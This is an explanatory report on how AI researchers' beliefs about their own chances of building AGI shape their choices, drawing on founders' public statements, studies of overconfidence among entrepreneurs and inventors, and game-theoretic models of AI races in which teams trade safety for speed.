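# How AI researchers' beliefs about their own chances of building AGI affect what they do

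## What does it mean to believe that you might build AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. A handful of companies are trying to build one, and some of their founders and researchers have thought that they or their team might succeed. Someone who believes this may take risks to get there sooner, keep results from rivals, excuse conduct that would otherwise trouble them, or want personal control over the outcome. The belief could also make them more careful, since the mistakes would be theirs. These effects matter for safety because the same people help decide how fast to train AI systems, how thoroughly to test them and whether to stop.

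Six companies recur in this report. DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, as a non-profit in December 2015. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Musk left OpenAI in 2018 (Morris, 2024) and started xAI in 2023 to build the Grok models. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and its only planned product is a safe superintelligent system. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up its own superintelligence group in 2025. Each of the six is, or wants to be, a frontier lab, the field's term for a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability.

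### AGI and transformative AI

Definitions of AGI differ enough to change what researchers mean when they estimate their chances of building it. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A looser definition, "generally smarter than humans", appears in Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The Independent's *Elon Musk says the next version of Grok will be AGI* uses a stricter one, which requires the system to match or surpass humans at all cognitive tasks.

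The term "AGI" is ambiguous partly because it covers two separate qualities, the range of things a system can do and how well it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, judging by range alone. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI for far longer than most, still doesn't think it has arrived in 2026, because a truly intelligent system, he argues, would not need to read the entire internet first.

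Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. A person can expect AGI without expecting transformative AI. John Carmack, the programmer behind the game *Doom*, who now runs a small AGI company called Keen Technologies, told Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* in early 2023 that he was forecasting "clear signs of life", meaning a being on a computer that most people would recognise as intelligent. He said this need not mean a huge economic impact. Altman has come to a similar distinction. In an August 2026 interview, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarises in Chinese, he admitted that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, and that he had underestimated the inertia of companies and of people's habits.

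### What the belief consists of

The thought "we might build AGI" combines three beliefs that a person can hold separately: that someone can build AGI soon, that their own team will be first, and that it matters who is first. Multiplying the probabilities a researcher assigns to the first two gives the researcher's "own odds", the probability they assign to their own team building AGI.

Take a researcher at a large lab who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and who thinks that if it does arrive, the lab has a 25% chance of having built it first. The lab's odds are then

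0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125, or 12.5%.

Suppose the researcher resigns, which lowers the lab's chance of being first from 25% to 24.9%. The lab's overall chance then falls from 12.5% to 0.50 × 0.249, or 12.45%. The researcher's contribution is the difference, 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. A person is pivotal if their choice changes the outcome, and this researcher almost certainly is not, even though the lab is a serious contender.

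Because the two estimates are multiplied, their errors multiply too. If a lab puts the chance of AGI within five years at 50% and its own chance of being first at 25%, but the true figures are 25% and 12.5%, each estimate is too high by a factor of two and the lab's overall odds are too high by a factor of four. Five labs that each put their own chance of being first at 25% also cannot all be right, because those chances add up to 125%.

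A researcher might build a career on one chance in 2,000 if they believe it matters who builds AGI first. Suppose they think the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 20% if a rival gets there first and 10% if their own lab does. A one-in-2,000 chance of making that difference lowers the risk by one in 20,000, which is 400,000 lives in expectation with eight billion people alive. A colleague who agrees with every probability but thinks the rival would be just as careful would expect to save no lives this way. So two researchers who give themselves the same odds can have completely different views of how important their work is. This calculation omits the possibility that a researcher's work may bring AGI closer for every lab, which counts against staying if a later arrival would be safer.

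People can also want to be involved for reasons that have little to do with doing it better than a rival. In October 2024, while he was raising billions for xAI, Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). In July 2025 he called a good outcome "most likely" but said he would want to be there to see AI even if it proved bad for humanity (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

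### The lone builder and the employee

Around 2000, people who believed they might build AGI were typically outsiders. AGI was then the cause of a small community that had kept going through the AI winter of the 1990s, when the field lost funding and interest. Ben Goertzel, one of its members, told Musser that other people considered anyone who talked about building real thinking machines "a nutcase". Such a person could imagine writing the decisive program more or less alone.

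Carmack has given the fullest recent defence of that picture. He told Dallas Innovates that the code for AGI would run to a few tens of thousands of lines, against 20 to 30 million for the Chrome browser, and would be "something that one person could write". The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he estimates that the part specifying the brain takes up about 40 megabytes, loosely coded. He concludes that the instructions for an intelligent being must be fairly short, even if the result is enormously complex. He conceded that "the smart money" was on a team. But he also thought that the large labs were all hiring from the same pool of academics and moving in the same direction, and he described himself as a random test point somewhere else in the space of possible solutions. This implies that he is hard to replace as well as clever, since perhaps nobody else would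 look where he was looking if he stopped.

A frontier lab in 2026 works on a larger scale. OpenAI trained its model GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI, at a site in Texas (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company also gave other AI models a significant role in supervising the training, which makes any one employee's contribution even harder to identify. In 2025, Keen was working on a robot that plays a real Atari console using a camera and a mechanical joystick, as Carmack described in a talk (Amii, 2025, *Keen Technologies Research Directions*). By then Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, had joined him. They aimed to build a genuine AI prototype by 2030, according to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development*.

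Carmack has put his own chance of building AGI at "a couple percent". If we take that as 2%, it is less than a sixth of the 12.5% in the large-lab example. But all of it would be lost if he gave up, so his personal contribution is 40 times that of the employee who resigns. He also decides for himself what to publish and when to stop. The employee is more likely to be on the winning team but has much less say over what the team does, while the founder or chief scientist of a large lab may have both high odds and a good deal of control. Evidence about one of these people may therefore not apply to another.

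### Odds that builders have stated in public

Carmack is unusual in having given numbers for both the timing and his own chances. In 2019, according to The Decoder, he put the chance of signs of life by 2030 at 50%, and by the time he raised $20 million for Keen in August 2022 he had moved to 55 to 60%. A few months later he told Dallas Innovates 60% by 2030 and 95% by 2050. He was far more modest about his own chances, and said it would be "incredibly hubristic" to be confident of getting there before OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese labs. He went ahead because success would be worth trillions of dollars, and 2% of even one trillion is $20 billion, a thousand times what his investors had put in. People who think their own chances are low can still decide to try if the stakes look large enough.

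Musk's estimates are about a particular model, Grok 5. He posted that he now thought xAI had "a chance of reaching AGI" with it, and added, "Never thought that before." TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* dates the post to 17 September 2025. On 18 October he put the probability at "10% and rising". TeslaMagz, a fan site and the weakest source here, quotes that second post and also quotes him as writing that "Grok 5 will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI", which is hard to reconcile with 10%. TechRadar had expected the model by the end of 2025, but it was still unreleased in November 2026.

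OpenAI's leaders went further in the summer of 2026. On an investing podcast in July, Altman called AGI very close and said that GPT-5.6, then the company's newest model, was near the threshold. He also acknowledged that he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress and its coming models, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* (in Chinese). On 3 September, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters, "I think we're there," but left others to decide for themselves. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) soon reported objections from Australian specialists. For anyone who shares Brockman's view, whether their team might build AGI is already settled, and the open questions are what to build next and what to do with it.

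Of these speakers, only Carmack put a number on being first. Musk's 10% was his estimate of the chance that one model would qualify as AGI, Altman spoke about how near AGI was, and Brockman described an existing product.

### Belief and sales pitch

Nearly all of these statements had an audience with money or talent to offer. Musk forecast in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than humans by the following year, and Morris notes that he was then asking investors for billions to raise xAI's valuation to as much as $18 billion. Seventeen months later, he wrote the post saying that he had never before thought xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with its next model. If we take him at his word, he was raising money on the prospect of imminent superhuman AI when he did not think his own company's next model could reach AGI. The two beliefs are consistent, because one is about when such AI will arrive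 and the other is about who will build it first, but an investor could easily have taken his forecast for AI in general as a forecast for xAI.

Brockman's claim is similarly poor evidence of what he believes, because he seems to have had nothing to lose by making it. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once attached contractual consequences to AGI. By September 2026 it no longer did, and Brockman described AGI to reporters as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that the word has become a marketing term with no downside to using it. That seems roughly right about the launch, although it does not show that Brockman was insincere.

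Carmack's figure deserves more trust, because it could only have made it harder for him to raise money. He told his investors that there was a "non-negligible chance" he would work out some of the important pieces, and he told a journalist that the bet "probably won't" succeed. He also didn't need outside money. The Decoder reports that he could have supplied the $20 million himself, but took it from others because being accountable for it would help him focus. Still, someone who thinks it hubristic to expect to be first has a reason to understate his chances, so Carmack may believe his are somewhat higher than he said.

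Private messages are only limited evidence of what people believe about their chances. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails from Musk's lawsuit and from OpenAI, Musk tells the new staff in December 2015 "I like the odds", and ten weeks later warns Brockman that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Musk was using the second message to argue for higher pay offers, and three days earlier he had written that it is better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so the warning may exaggerate his doubts even though it sounds more candid.

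### Why the evidence is indirect

No experiment has tested how believing they might build AGI affects the people who build AI. A researcher cannot randomly assign lab founders high or low estimates of their own chances, and there are few founders to study anyway. Outside an experiment, the belief rarely changes without other things changing too. When a lab's prospects improve, investors usually offer it more money and rivals watch it more closely, and either could change how the lab acts even if its staff's beliefs about their chances stayed the same.

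Researchers' careers can also affect their beliefs about whether they might build AGI. Carmack recalls that Altman invited him to a conference where Brockman and Sutskever tried to recruit him, and that their interest "planted the seed" for thinking about what role he could play. Labs look for people who take AGI seriously, and people who have spent years on a project have reasons to think it will work. If staff at a frontier lab are both confident and inclined to take risks, hiring may explain both traits.

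The remaining evidence is of several kinds, each with a different gap. Mathematical models of technology races let a theorist change a team's chances while holding everything else fixed, but the teams are hypothetical. Laboratory experiments put real people into contests, but usually for small sums and with no consequences for the rest of the world. Psychologists and economists have studied how entrepreneurs and others judge their own prospects, but it is unclear how closely founders of AI companies resemble them. Surveys of AI researchers mostly cover the field as a whole and seldom the respondent's own team. Court cases have revealed what some founders wrote to one another at the time. These messages are the most direct evidence of the belief itself, but they come from very few people and were selected by lawyers. The labs' own record shows what they published, released, delayed or halted,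 but much less about why. A lab might rush out a model because it is short of money, afraid of a rival or sure of its own success, and the release would look much the same from outside.

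## How well do people judge their own chances of success?

People can misjudge their own chances in several ways at once, and not always in the same direction. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy separated three kinds of overconfidence that psychologists had often treated as one. Overestimation means thinking one's performance is better than it is, like a student who believes she answered five questions correctly when she answered three. Overplacement means thinking one ranks higher among others than one does, as the same student would if she thought she had come top when half the class had beaten her. Overprecision means being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants, as she would be if she gave ranges she was 90% sure of and only half of them contained the right answer.

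A researcher's chances of building AGI depend on both how hard it is to build and how the researcher compares with competitors. The same researcher can therefore be too optimistic about how soon anyone will build AGI and too pessimistic about being first.

### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Moore and Healy gave 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, which were easy, medium or hard, and paid them partly by rank. After each quiz, but before seeing the answers, the participants estimated their own score and the score of a random person who had taken the same quiz earlier.

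| Quiz | Average score | Average guess at own score | Error about own score | Error about own lead over the other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, people thought they had scored about twice as high as they had, but they also ranked themselves too low against the other person. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores and ranked themselves too high.

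The explanation requires neither vanity nor modesty. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand, and they do this more when they are guessing about others. Suppose a participant expected a score of 5 and then learns that she got 1. Her best guess at the average score of the others is

w × 5 + (1 − w) × 1,

where w is the share of the variation in scores that she puts down to differences between people, rather than to the difficulty of the quiz. If w is one half, she guesses 3. If everyone in fact found the quiz as hard as she did, the others also averaged 1, and she has placed herself two points too low. When she is unsure of her own score as well, her guess about herself also drifts up towards 5, though not as far, and she ends up overestimating herself and underplacing herself at the same time.

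The effect can be large. In an earlier experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves an average 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, even though the chances of two contestants must average 50%.

Overprecision did not reverse in this way. When participants gave a range they were about 90% sure of, it contained the true score 73% of the time, and only 55% of the time when they made the estimate before the quiz. Errors about their own scores did not steadily shrink with practice over the 18 quizzes, even though participants received full results after each one.

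### What this predicts for AGI

AGI has been a very hard task for most of the field's history, so these results suggest that a typical person attempting it would overestimate their progress but think others were more likely to succeed. Carmack's forecasts fit this pattern, since he was confident about the timing but modest about his own chances.

The two errors can cancel out when people estimate their own chance of success. Suppose the true chance that AGI is built within some period is 20%, and a lab's true chance of being first, if it is built, is 10%. The lab then has a 2% chance of being the first to build AGI in that period. A founder who puts these chances at 40% and 5% also arrives at 2%, but overestimates how close AGI is and how far ahead rivals are. Either belief could be a reason to hurry.

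The theory predicts the opposite when a task turns out easier than expected. People who do surprisingly well credit the result partly to the task being easy and partly to their own skill, and so overplace themselves. Large language models improved faster than many researchers had expected. If Moore and Healy are right, each lab would have credited some of this shared improvement to its own talent, and several labs could have come to think they were ahead. This is a large extrapolation from trivia quizzes. Labs can also see how rivals' released models score on public tests, and better information about others reduces the error.

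These averages may also not apply to founders, who choose what to compete in rather than taking whichever quiz comes next, as the participants did.

### Business owners and inventors

Studies of people who did choose their contest find much more overplacement. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, typically about a year earlier. The owners gave their own business an average chance of success of 8.1 in 10, and a third of them said 10 in 10. They gave "any business like yours" an average of 5.9 in 10. About 68% thought their own odds were better than those of similar businesses, and only 5% thought they were worse. Earlier studies had suggested that at best half of new businesses last five years under the same owner.

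The owners' optimism was also almost unrelated to how well prepared they were. Cooper and colleagues found that education, experience, starting capital and other factors that past research had linked to success together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave.

However, the owners answered the survey after they had committed their money, and the median owner was already working at least 60 hours a week. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate an option's merits once they have chosen it, so the owners may have been less sure of success when they decided to go into business. The survey also did not define success. Most of the businesses were shops and services, which are more familiar than building AGI.

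Inventors are a closer comparison, because most of them fail and a few do extremely well. Astebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, examined 1,091 inventions, of which 7–9% reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money and six returned more than 1,400%. Someone who had invested in all the inventions would have earned 11.4% a year before tax, more than from a safe investment but less than the long-run return on early-stage venture capital. Low success rates alone therefore do not show that inventors misjudge their chances, because an inventor could know the odds and still go ahead for the small chance of an enormous return, as Carmack did.

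*Basic statistics on the success rate and profits for independent inventors* (Astebro, 1998) found that independent inventors' inventions were four to eight times less likely to reach the market than those of established firms.

Inventors' behaviour after bad news is better evidence of misjudgement. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* followed inventors who had received reliable advice to stop. Of these, 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. Inventors were more optimistic than the general population and more overconfident in their own judgement. After the advice, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, but overconfidence had no effect. Past spending also made inventors carry on. Optimism and past spending could also lead an AI lab that has spent years and billions on one approach to discount a warning, although no comparable study of AI labs exists.

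### An experiment on entering a market

The best-known experiment on overplacement in business is Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, every player had $10 and decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight players. Those who stayed out kept their $10. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and the other entrants lost $10. The ranking was random in half of the rounds. In the rest, it depended on puzzles or a trivia quiz that the players would take at the end, so they had to bet on their own skill without feedback.

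*Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019), which set out to repeat Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, also lists the original results. Entrants as a group made an average of $16.87 a round when ranks were random and lost $1.56 when ranks were based on skill. Since each surplus entrant costs the group $10, nearly two more people entered each round when ranks depended on skill. The effect was larger among players who had volunteered knowing that skill at sports and current-affairs trivia would affect their pay. Entrants in these groups together gained $13.96 a round with random ranks and lost $13.13 with skill-based ranks. Most players forecast the number of entrants accurately, so they knew the market would be crowded and entered anyway. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that the volunteers had forgotten that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason.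 A researcher who has usually been the most capable person in a group could make the same mistake about a rival lab, which is full of people with the same history.

The finding has not held up well. Six of the eight original sessions had only male players, whereas Danková and Servátka ran the game in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women. Their entrants made $29.27 a round with random ranks and $26.15 with skill-based ones, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Leaving out two sessions that were not properly comparable gave weak support for the original result (p = 0.08). Volunteering for a test of skill reduced entry overall, because women who had volunteered entered less often. This was sensible, since they did worse on the sports and current-affairs quiz. A second experiment, which used sums instead of trivia, found no effect of skill or of volunteering.

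The replication does not establish an effect confined to men. Men who had volunteered for a test of skill entered only slightly more often than other men, and that difference could also be due to chance. Such an effect would still be relevant to the founders of frontier labs, most of whom have been men.

Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, also object to the original experiment's reasoning. If only a few can win, it makes sense to stay out when ranks are random and to enter when you have some evidence that you are good, so more entry in the skill rounds does not prove overconfidence. This is a fair criticism of the comparison between rounds, but it does not explain why the volunteers lost money as a group, since people who weighed their evidence correctly would not, on average, lose money by entering.

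### Why founders err upwards even when the average estimate is right

Founders can be too optimistic as a group even if the population they come from is not. Suppose 200 researchers are each considering whether to start an AGI lab. Half have a true chance of success of 4%, and the other half 8%. In each half, a quarter underestimate their chance by four percentage points, a quarter overestimate it by the same amount, and the rest get it right. Anyone who puts their own chance at 8% or more starts a lab. The 100 researchers who do so put their chance at 9% on average, but their true average is 7%.

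| Group | People | Average estimate | Average true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 6% | 6% |
| Those who start a lab | 100 | 9% | 7% |
| Those who stay out | 100 | 3% | 5% |

The population as a whole has no bias. The founders' true chance of success averages 7%, compared with 6% for the population, but they are too optimistic and put it at 9% on average. Half of them overestimate their chances and none underestimates them, because everyone who underestimated their chances stayed out. If the bar rises so that only people who believe they have a 12% chance go ahead, the 25 remaining founders all have a true chance of 8%, and the gap between belief and true chance doubles to four percentage points.

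A careful founder could correct for this error, which comes from taking one's own estimate at face value. Of the 75 people who estimate their chance at 8%, 50 are right and 25 have a true chance of only 4%. Their average chance is about 6.7%, so someone with an estimate of 8% should lower it to that.

Hogarth and Karelaia show the same thing by simulating entrepreneurs who decide whether to enter a market based on an imperfect signal of their own skill. In their toughest market, only people in the top 16% for skill can succeed. If the signal is uncorrelated with true skill, 84% of entrants fail, compared with 8% if the correlation is 0.9. Some entrants fail even if people underrate themselves on average, so a high failure rate among founders does not show that people in general are overconfident. A survey of existing founders, such as Cooper and colleagues', cannot show this either, because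 it leaves out everyone who decided against starting a business.

These conditions are about as bad as they could be for AGI. Few can be first, and nobody can practise building AGI and learn from the results, so people's sense of their own ability to build it is weak evidence of that ability. Investors may then select for confidence again, since venture capitalists look for it in the people they fund, according to research cited by Hogarth and Karelaia. Employees probably add to this selection by joining the lab they expect to win. The founders and staff of a well-funded lab are therefore likely to be more optimistic about their own chances than equally able people elsewhere, even if working at a lab doesn't change anyone's beliefs.

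### The record in AI

Some of the most famous failed forecasts in AI came from researchers predicting where their own work would lead. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. He and Allen Newell had recently helped write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, and had good reason to think they were ahead of everyone else. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. No computer beat the reigning world chess champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. Deep Blue grew out of a student project at Simon's own university, but it relied on searching enormous numbers of positions rather than on the human-like shortcuts he favoured.

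Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he later disputed the quotation, so it is weak evidence. Douglas Lenat's forecast was more directly about his own project. In 1984 he began Cyc, which aimed to encode common sense by hand as logical rules until the system had enough knowledge to learn by reading. He planned for it to take about a decade, and he was still working on it when he died in 2023.

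Simon, Minsky and Lenat made errors of overestimation and overprecision more than of overplacement. They were among the leaders of their field, but they still misjudged how far it had to go.

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI looked just as overconfident at first. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has recalled that the front page of its first business plan had one sentence, about building the world's first AGI. Altman has said that when OpenAI announced in 2015 that it would work on AGI, people thought its founders were insane. Both companies later reached the frontier of AI research, so their founders judged their prospects better than the sceptics did.

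Not all the insiders were confident. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk emailed its leaders that he saw a 0% chance of OpenAI being relevant beside DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources. OpenAI then got far more resources, starting with a billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019, so its success does not prove him wrong. The case shows how much a lab's chances can depend on money it has not yet raised.

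These two companies are a poor basis for judging the belief. Like DeepMind, the Californian company Vicarious began in 2010, aimed at human-level AI, and had money from Musk and Peter Thiel's fund. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious in 2022 for its robotics business, and few people now cite its founders' confidence. One survey counted 72 active AGI projects in 2020. Since only one can be first, their average chance of being first cannot exceed 1.4%. If every project had put its own chance at 10%, the winner would have looked far-sighted, but the estimates would have been at least seven times too high on average.

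To test these estimates fairly, researchers would have to find everyone who gave themselves a 10% chance and check whether about one in ten succeeded. Nobody has the data to do this for AGI. Reaching the frontier is also an easier goal than the one in DeepMind's business plan, so even the founders who got there have not shown that their original estimate was right.

### Does society need overconfident people?

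Even if founders are too optimistic, other people may gain from it. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, argue that overconfident people give a group information that it would otherwise lose. Suppose several researchers each have some private evidence about which approach to AI will work. If the first few choose the same approach, the next may sensibly copy them even when their own evidence points elsewhere, and later choices then reveal nothing new. Overconfident researchers act on their own evidence instead of following the crowd, which reveals that evidence to everyone else. They also make more mistakes and fail more often, so a group does best with some of them but not too many. Carmack's description of himself as a random test point fits this argument.

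Confidence may also improve a person's real chances. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009) lists ambition, morale, resolve, persistence and more credible bluffing among the advantages researchers have proposed for confidence. A founder who sounds certain may attract the staff and money that make success more likely, so an estimate that was too high at first can become roughly accurate.

Hogarth and Karelaia reject the idea that society benefits from overconfidence. In their simulations, moving from severe underconfidence to severe overconfidence halves missed opportunities in the easiest market but reduces them by only 19% in the toughest, and failures rise in both. Better judgement reduces both missed opportunities and failures, so they would rather train people to assess themselves accurately. However, their model counts a failed venture only as a loss and leaves out what others learn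 from it, which is the benefit Bernardo and Welch describe. In research that benefit can be large, since a well-documented failure saves the next team from repeating it, but it is smaller if the lab keeps its results secret.

In Bernardo and Welch's argument, overconfident people bear the harm from their own mistakes. That is mostly true of an inventor who wastes their savings or a lab that runs out of money. But if a lab builds a powerful system and overestimates its ability to control it, people who had no say in the attempt could also be harmed. The case for tolerating overconfidence is therefore much stronger in choosing what to research than in deciding whether a system is safe to train or release.

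## What does the theory of technology races predict?

Economists have modelled patent races since the late 1970s. In the early models, a firm that hurried could waste its own money, but its research endangered nobody else. Models of AI races add the possibility of a disaster that harms every competitor, and they let each team skip precautions to move faster. These models predict how a belief would affect a calculating competitor's choices, but they aren't evidence of what any founder has done.

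### A race in which precautions cost speed

Most later work starts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

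A careful team can therefore lose to a less capable one. A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6, while a team with capability 1 and safety 0.2 scores 0.8. The second team wins and then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity represents the belief that it matters who builds AGI first. Skill counts for more when the maximum skill level, µ, is large, because dropping precautions then makes up for only a small part of the difference between teams.

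Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium in three cases, which differ in what the teams know about capability. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice. In an example with two teams and µ = 2, setting e = 1 means that a team gains only if it wins and its AI works, so its expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by s.

**When nobody's capability is known**, both teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/2, which is worth s × d/2. The cut also lowers its payoff by d in the half of races it would have won anyway, an average loss of d/2. The loss exceeds the gain whenever s is below 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is 0. In general, s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

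**Each team knows only its own capability, x.** The formula is now s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Here that gives s = x/2. If the rival follows this rule, its score is half its capability. A team that chooses s then beats any rival with a capability below 2(x − s), which happens with probability x − s. Its expected payoff is s(x − s), which is highest when s = x/2, so the team does best by following the same rule. Averaged over all possible winners, the risk of disaster is 1/3.

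**Everyone's capability is public.** The weaker team can raise its score to its full capability by abandoning all precautions, so the leader is sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than its lead, Δ. The general formula for the leader's safety level is s = Δ/e, capped at 1. A lead of size Δ has probability density (2 − Δ)/2, and the average risk over all leads is 5/12.

The same formulas give the risk of disaster for other races:

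| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 23% |

Knowledge makes the most difference in the first column. With five teams, which is closer to the number of frontier labs, competition has already removed most of the precautions, and knowledge adds only seven percentage points to the risk. Halving enmity reduces the risk by almost half when teams have any information. In this model, how much a founder minds losing can affect the risk more than what the founder knows about the odds.

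### The weak team gambles

When teams know only their own capability, teams that are more confident of winning take more care. In one example, a team with capability 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with capability 1.8 chooses 0.9. Each team's safety level in this example equals its chance of winning. The stronger team will probably win anyway, so it has a lot to lose from an accident, while the weaker team has little to lose and can win only by reducing safety.

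Even so, the total risk is higher than when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know its capability behaves like an average competitor and takes full precautions. Once each team knows its own capability, the weaker ones take fewer precautions, which raises their scores towards those of the strong teams. Scores are then spread over a range of 1 instead of 2, so a team that cuts safety slightly overtakes twice as many possible rivals, and even the strong teams cut safety a little. The risk is no higher than 33% because the strong team usually wins.

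Public knowledge of teams' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Suppose the stronger team has a capability of 1.8. If it doesn't know its rival's capability, it runs a 10% risk of disaster. If it learns that the rival is at 0.4, it can take full precautions. If it learns that the rival is at 1.7, only 0.1 behind, it runs a 90% risk.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the case in which no team knows its own capability or its rivals', because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Labs in 2026 can compare their released models on public tests, but not the models they keep to themselves, so they are somewhere between the case in which each team knows only its own capability and the case in which every team knows everyone's.

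### What mistaken beliefs would do

Teams in the model may lack information, but they never hold false beliefs. An extension of the worked example, which is not in the original paper, shows the effect of such errors. Suppose each team has information only about its own capability and overrates it by 20%. A team with a capability of 1 then acts as if it had 1.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Each team still expects its rival to follow the x/2 rule.

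| Error about own capability | Risk if one team makes it | Risk if both make it |
|---|---|---|
| Overrates by 20% | 30% | 23% |
| None | 33% | 33% |
| Underrates by 20% | 41% | 47% |

Overplacement makes the race safer in this model, because a team that thinks it is ahead takes more precautions. It also makes the team more likely to lose. Against an accurate rival, a team that overrates itself wins 42% of the time, and one that underrates itself wins 58%. So even if optimists are more likely to start labs, competitors who fear they are behind are more likely to win the race. People ranked themselves too low on Moore and Healy's hard quizzes, and in this model that error makes the race more dangerous.

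Overconfidence about safety has the opposite effect. Suppose both teams judge their own capability correctly but believe a disaster is a fifth less likely than it is, whatever precautions they take. At a safety level of 0.5, for example, they think the risk is 40% when it is 50%. Precautions then seem to reduce the risk by less, so each team cuts them and expects its rival to do the same. In the new equilibrium, the actual risk of disaster rises from 33% to 55%. If they think disaster is half as likely as it is, the actual risk rises to 92%.

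These figures depend on the worked example and are not estimates for real labs. But they show why "overconfidence" is too broad a term to predict what a founder will do. If a founder overrates both the team's lead and its ability to control the system, the two errors have opposite effects on what the founder does. In this example, when each error is 20%, overrating control has the larger effect.

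### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that leaves room for luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m is what they call decisiveness. If m = 0, the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.5 wins 73% of the time if m = 2 and 95% if m = 6. As m grows without limit, the original rule returns.

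This changes one of the original results. Public knowledge is now more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is decisive enough. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous at about m = 6. Below that, luck can easily cancel a narrow lead, so closely matched states gain less by cutting corners. But states that learn they are far apart still compete less. However decisive the race is, it is still at least as safe for states not to know even their own capability as it is for them to have private knowledge.

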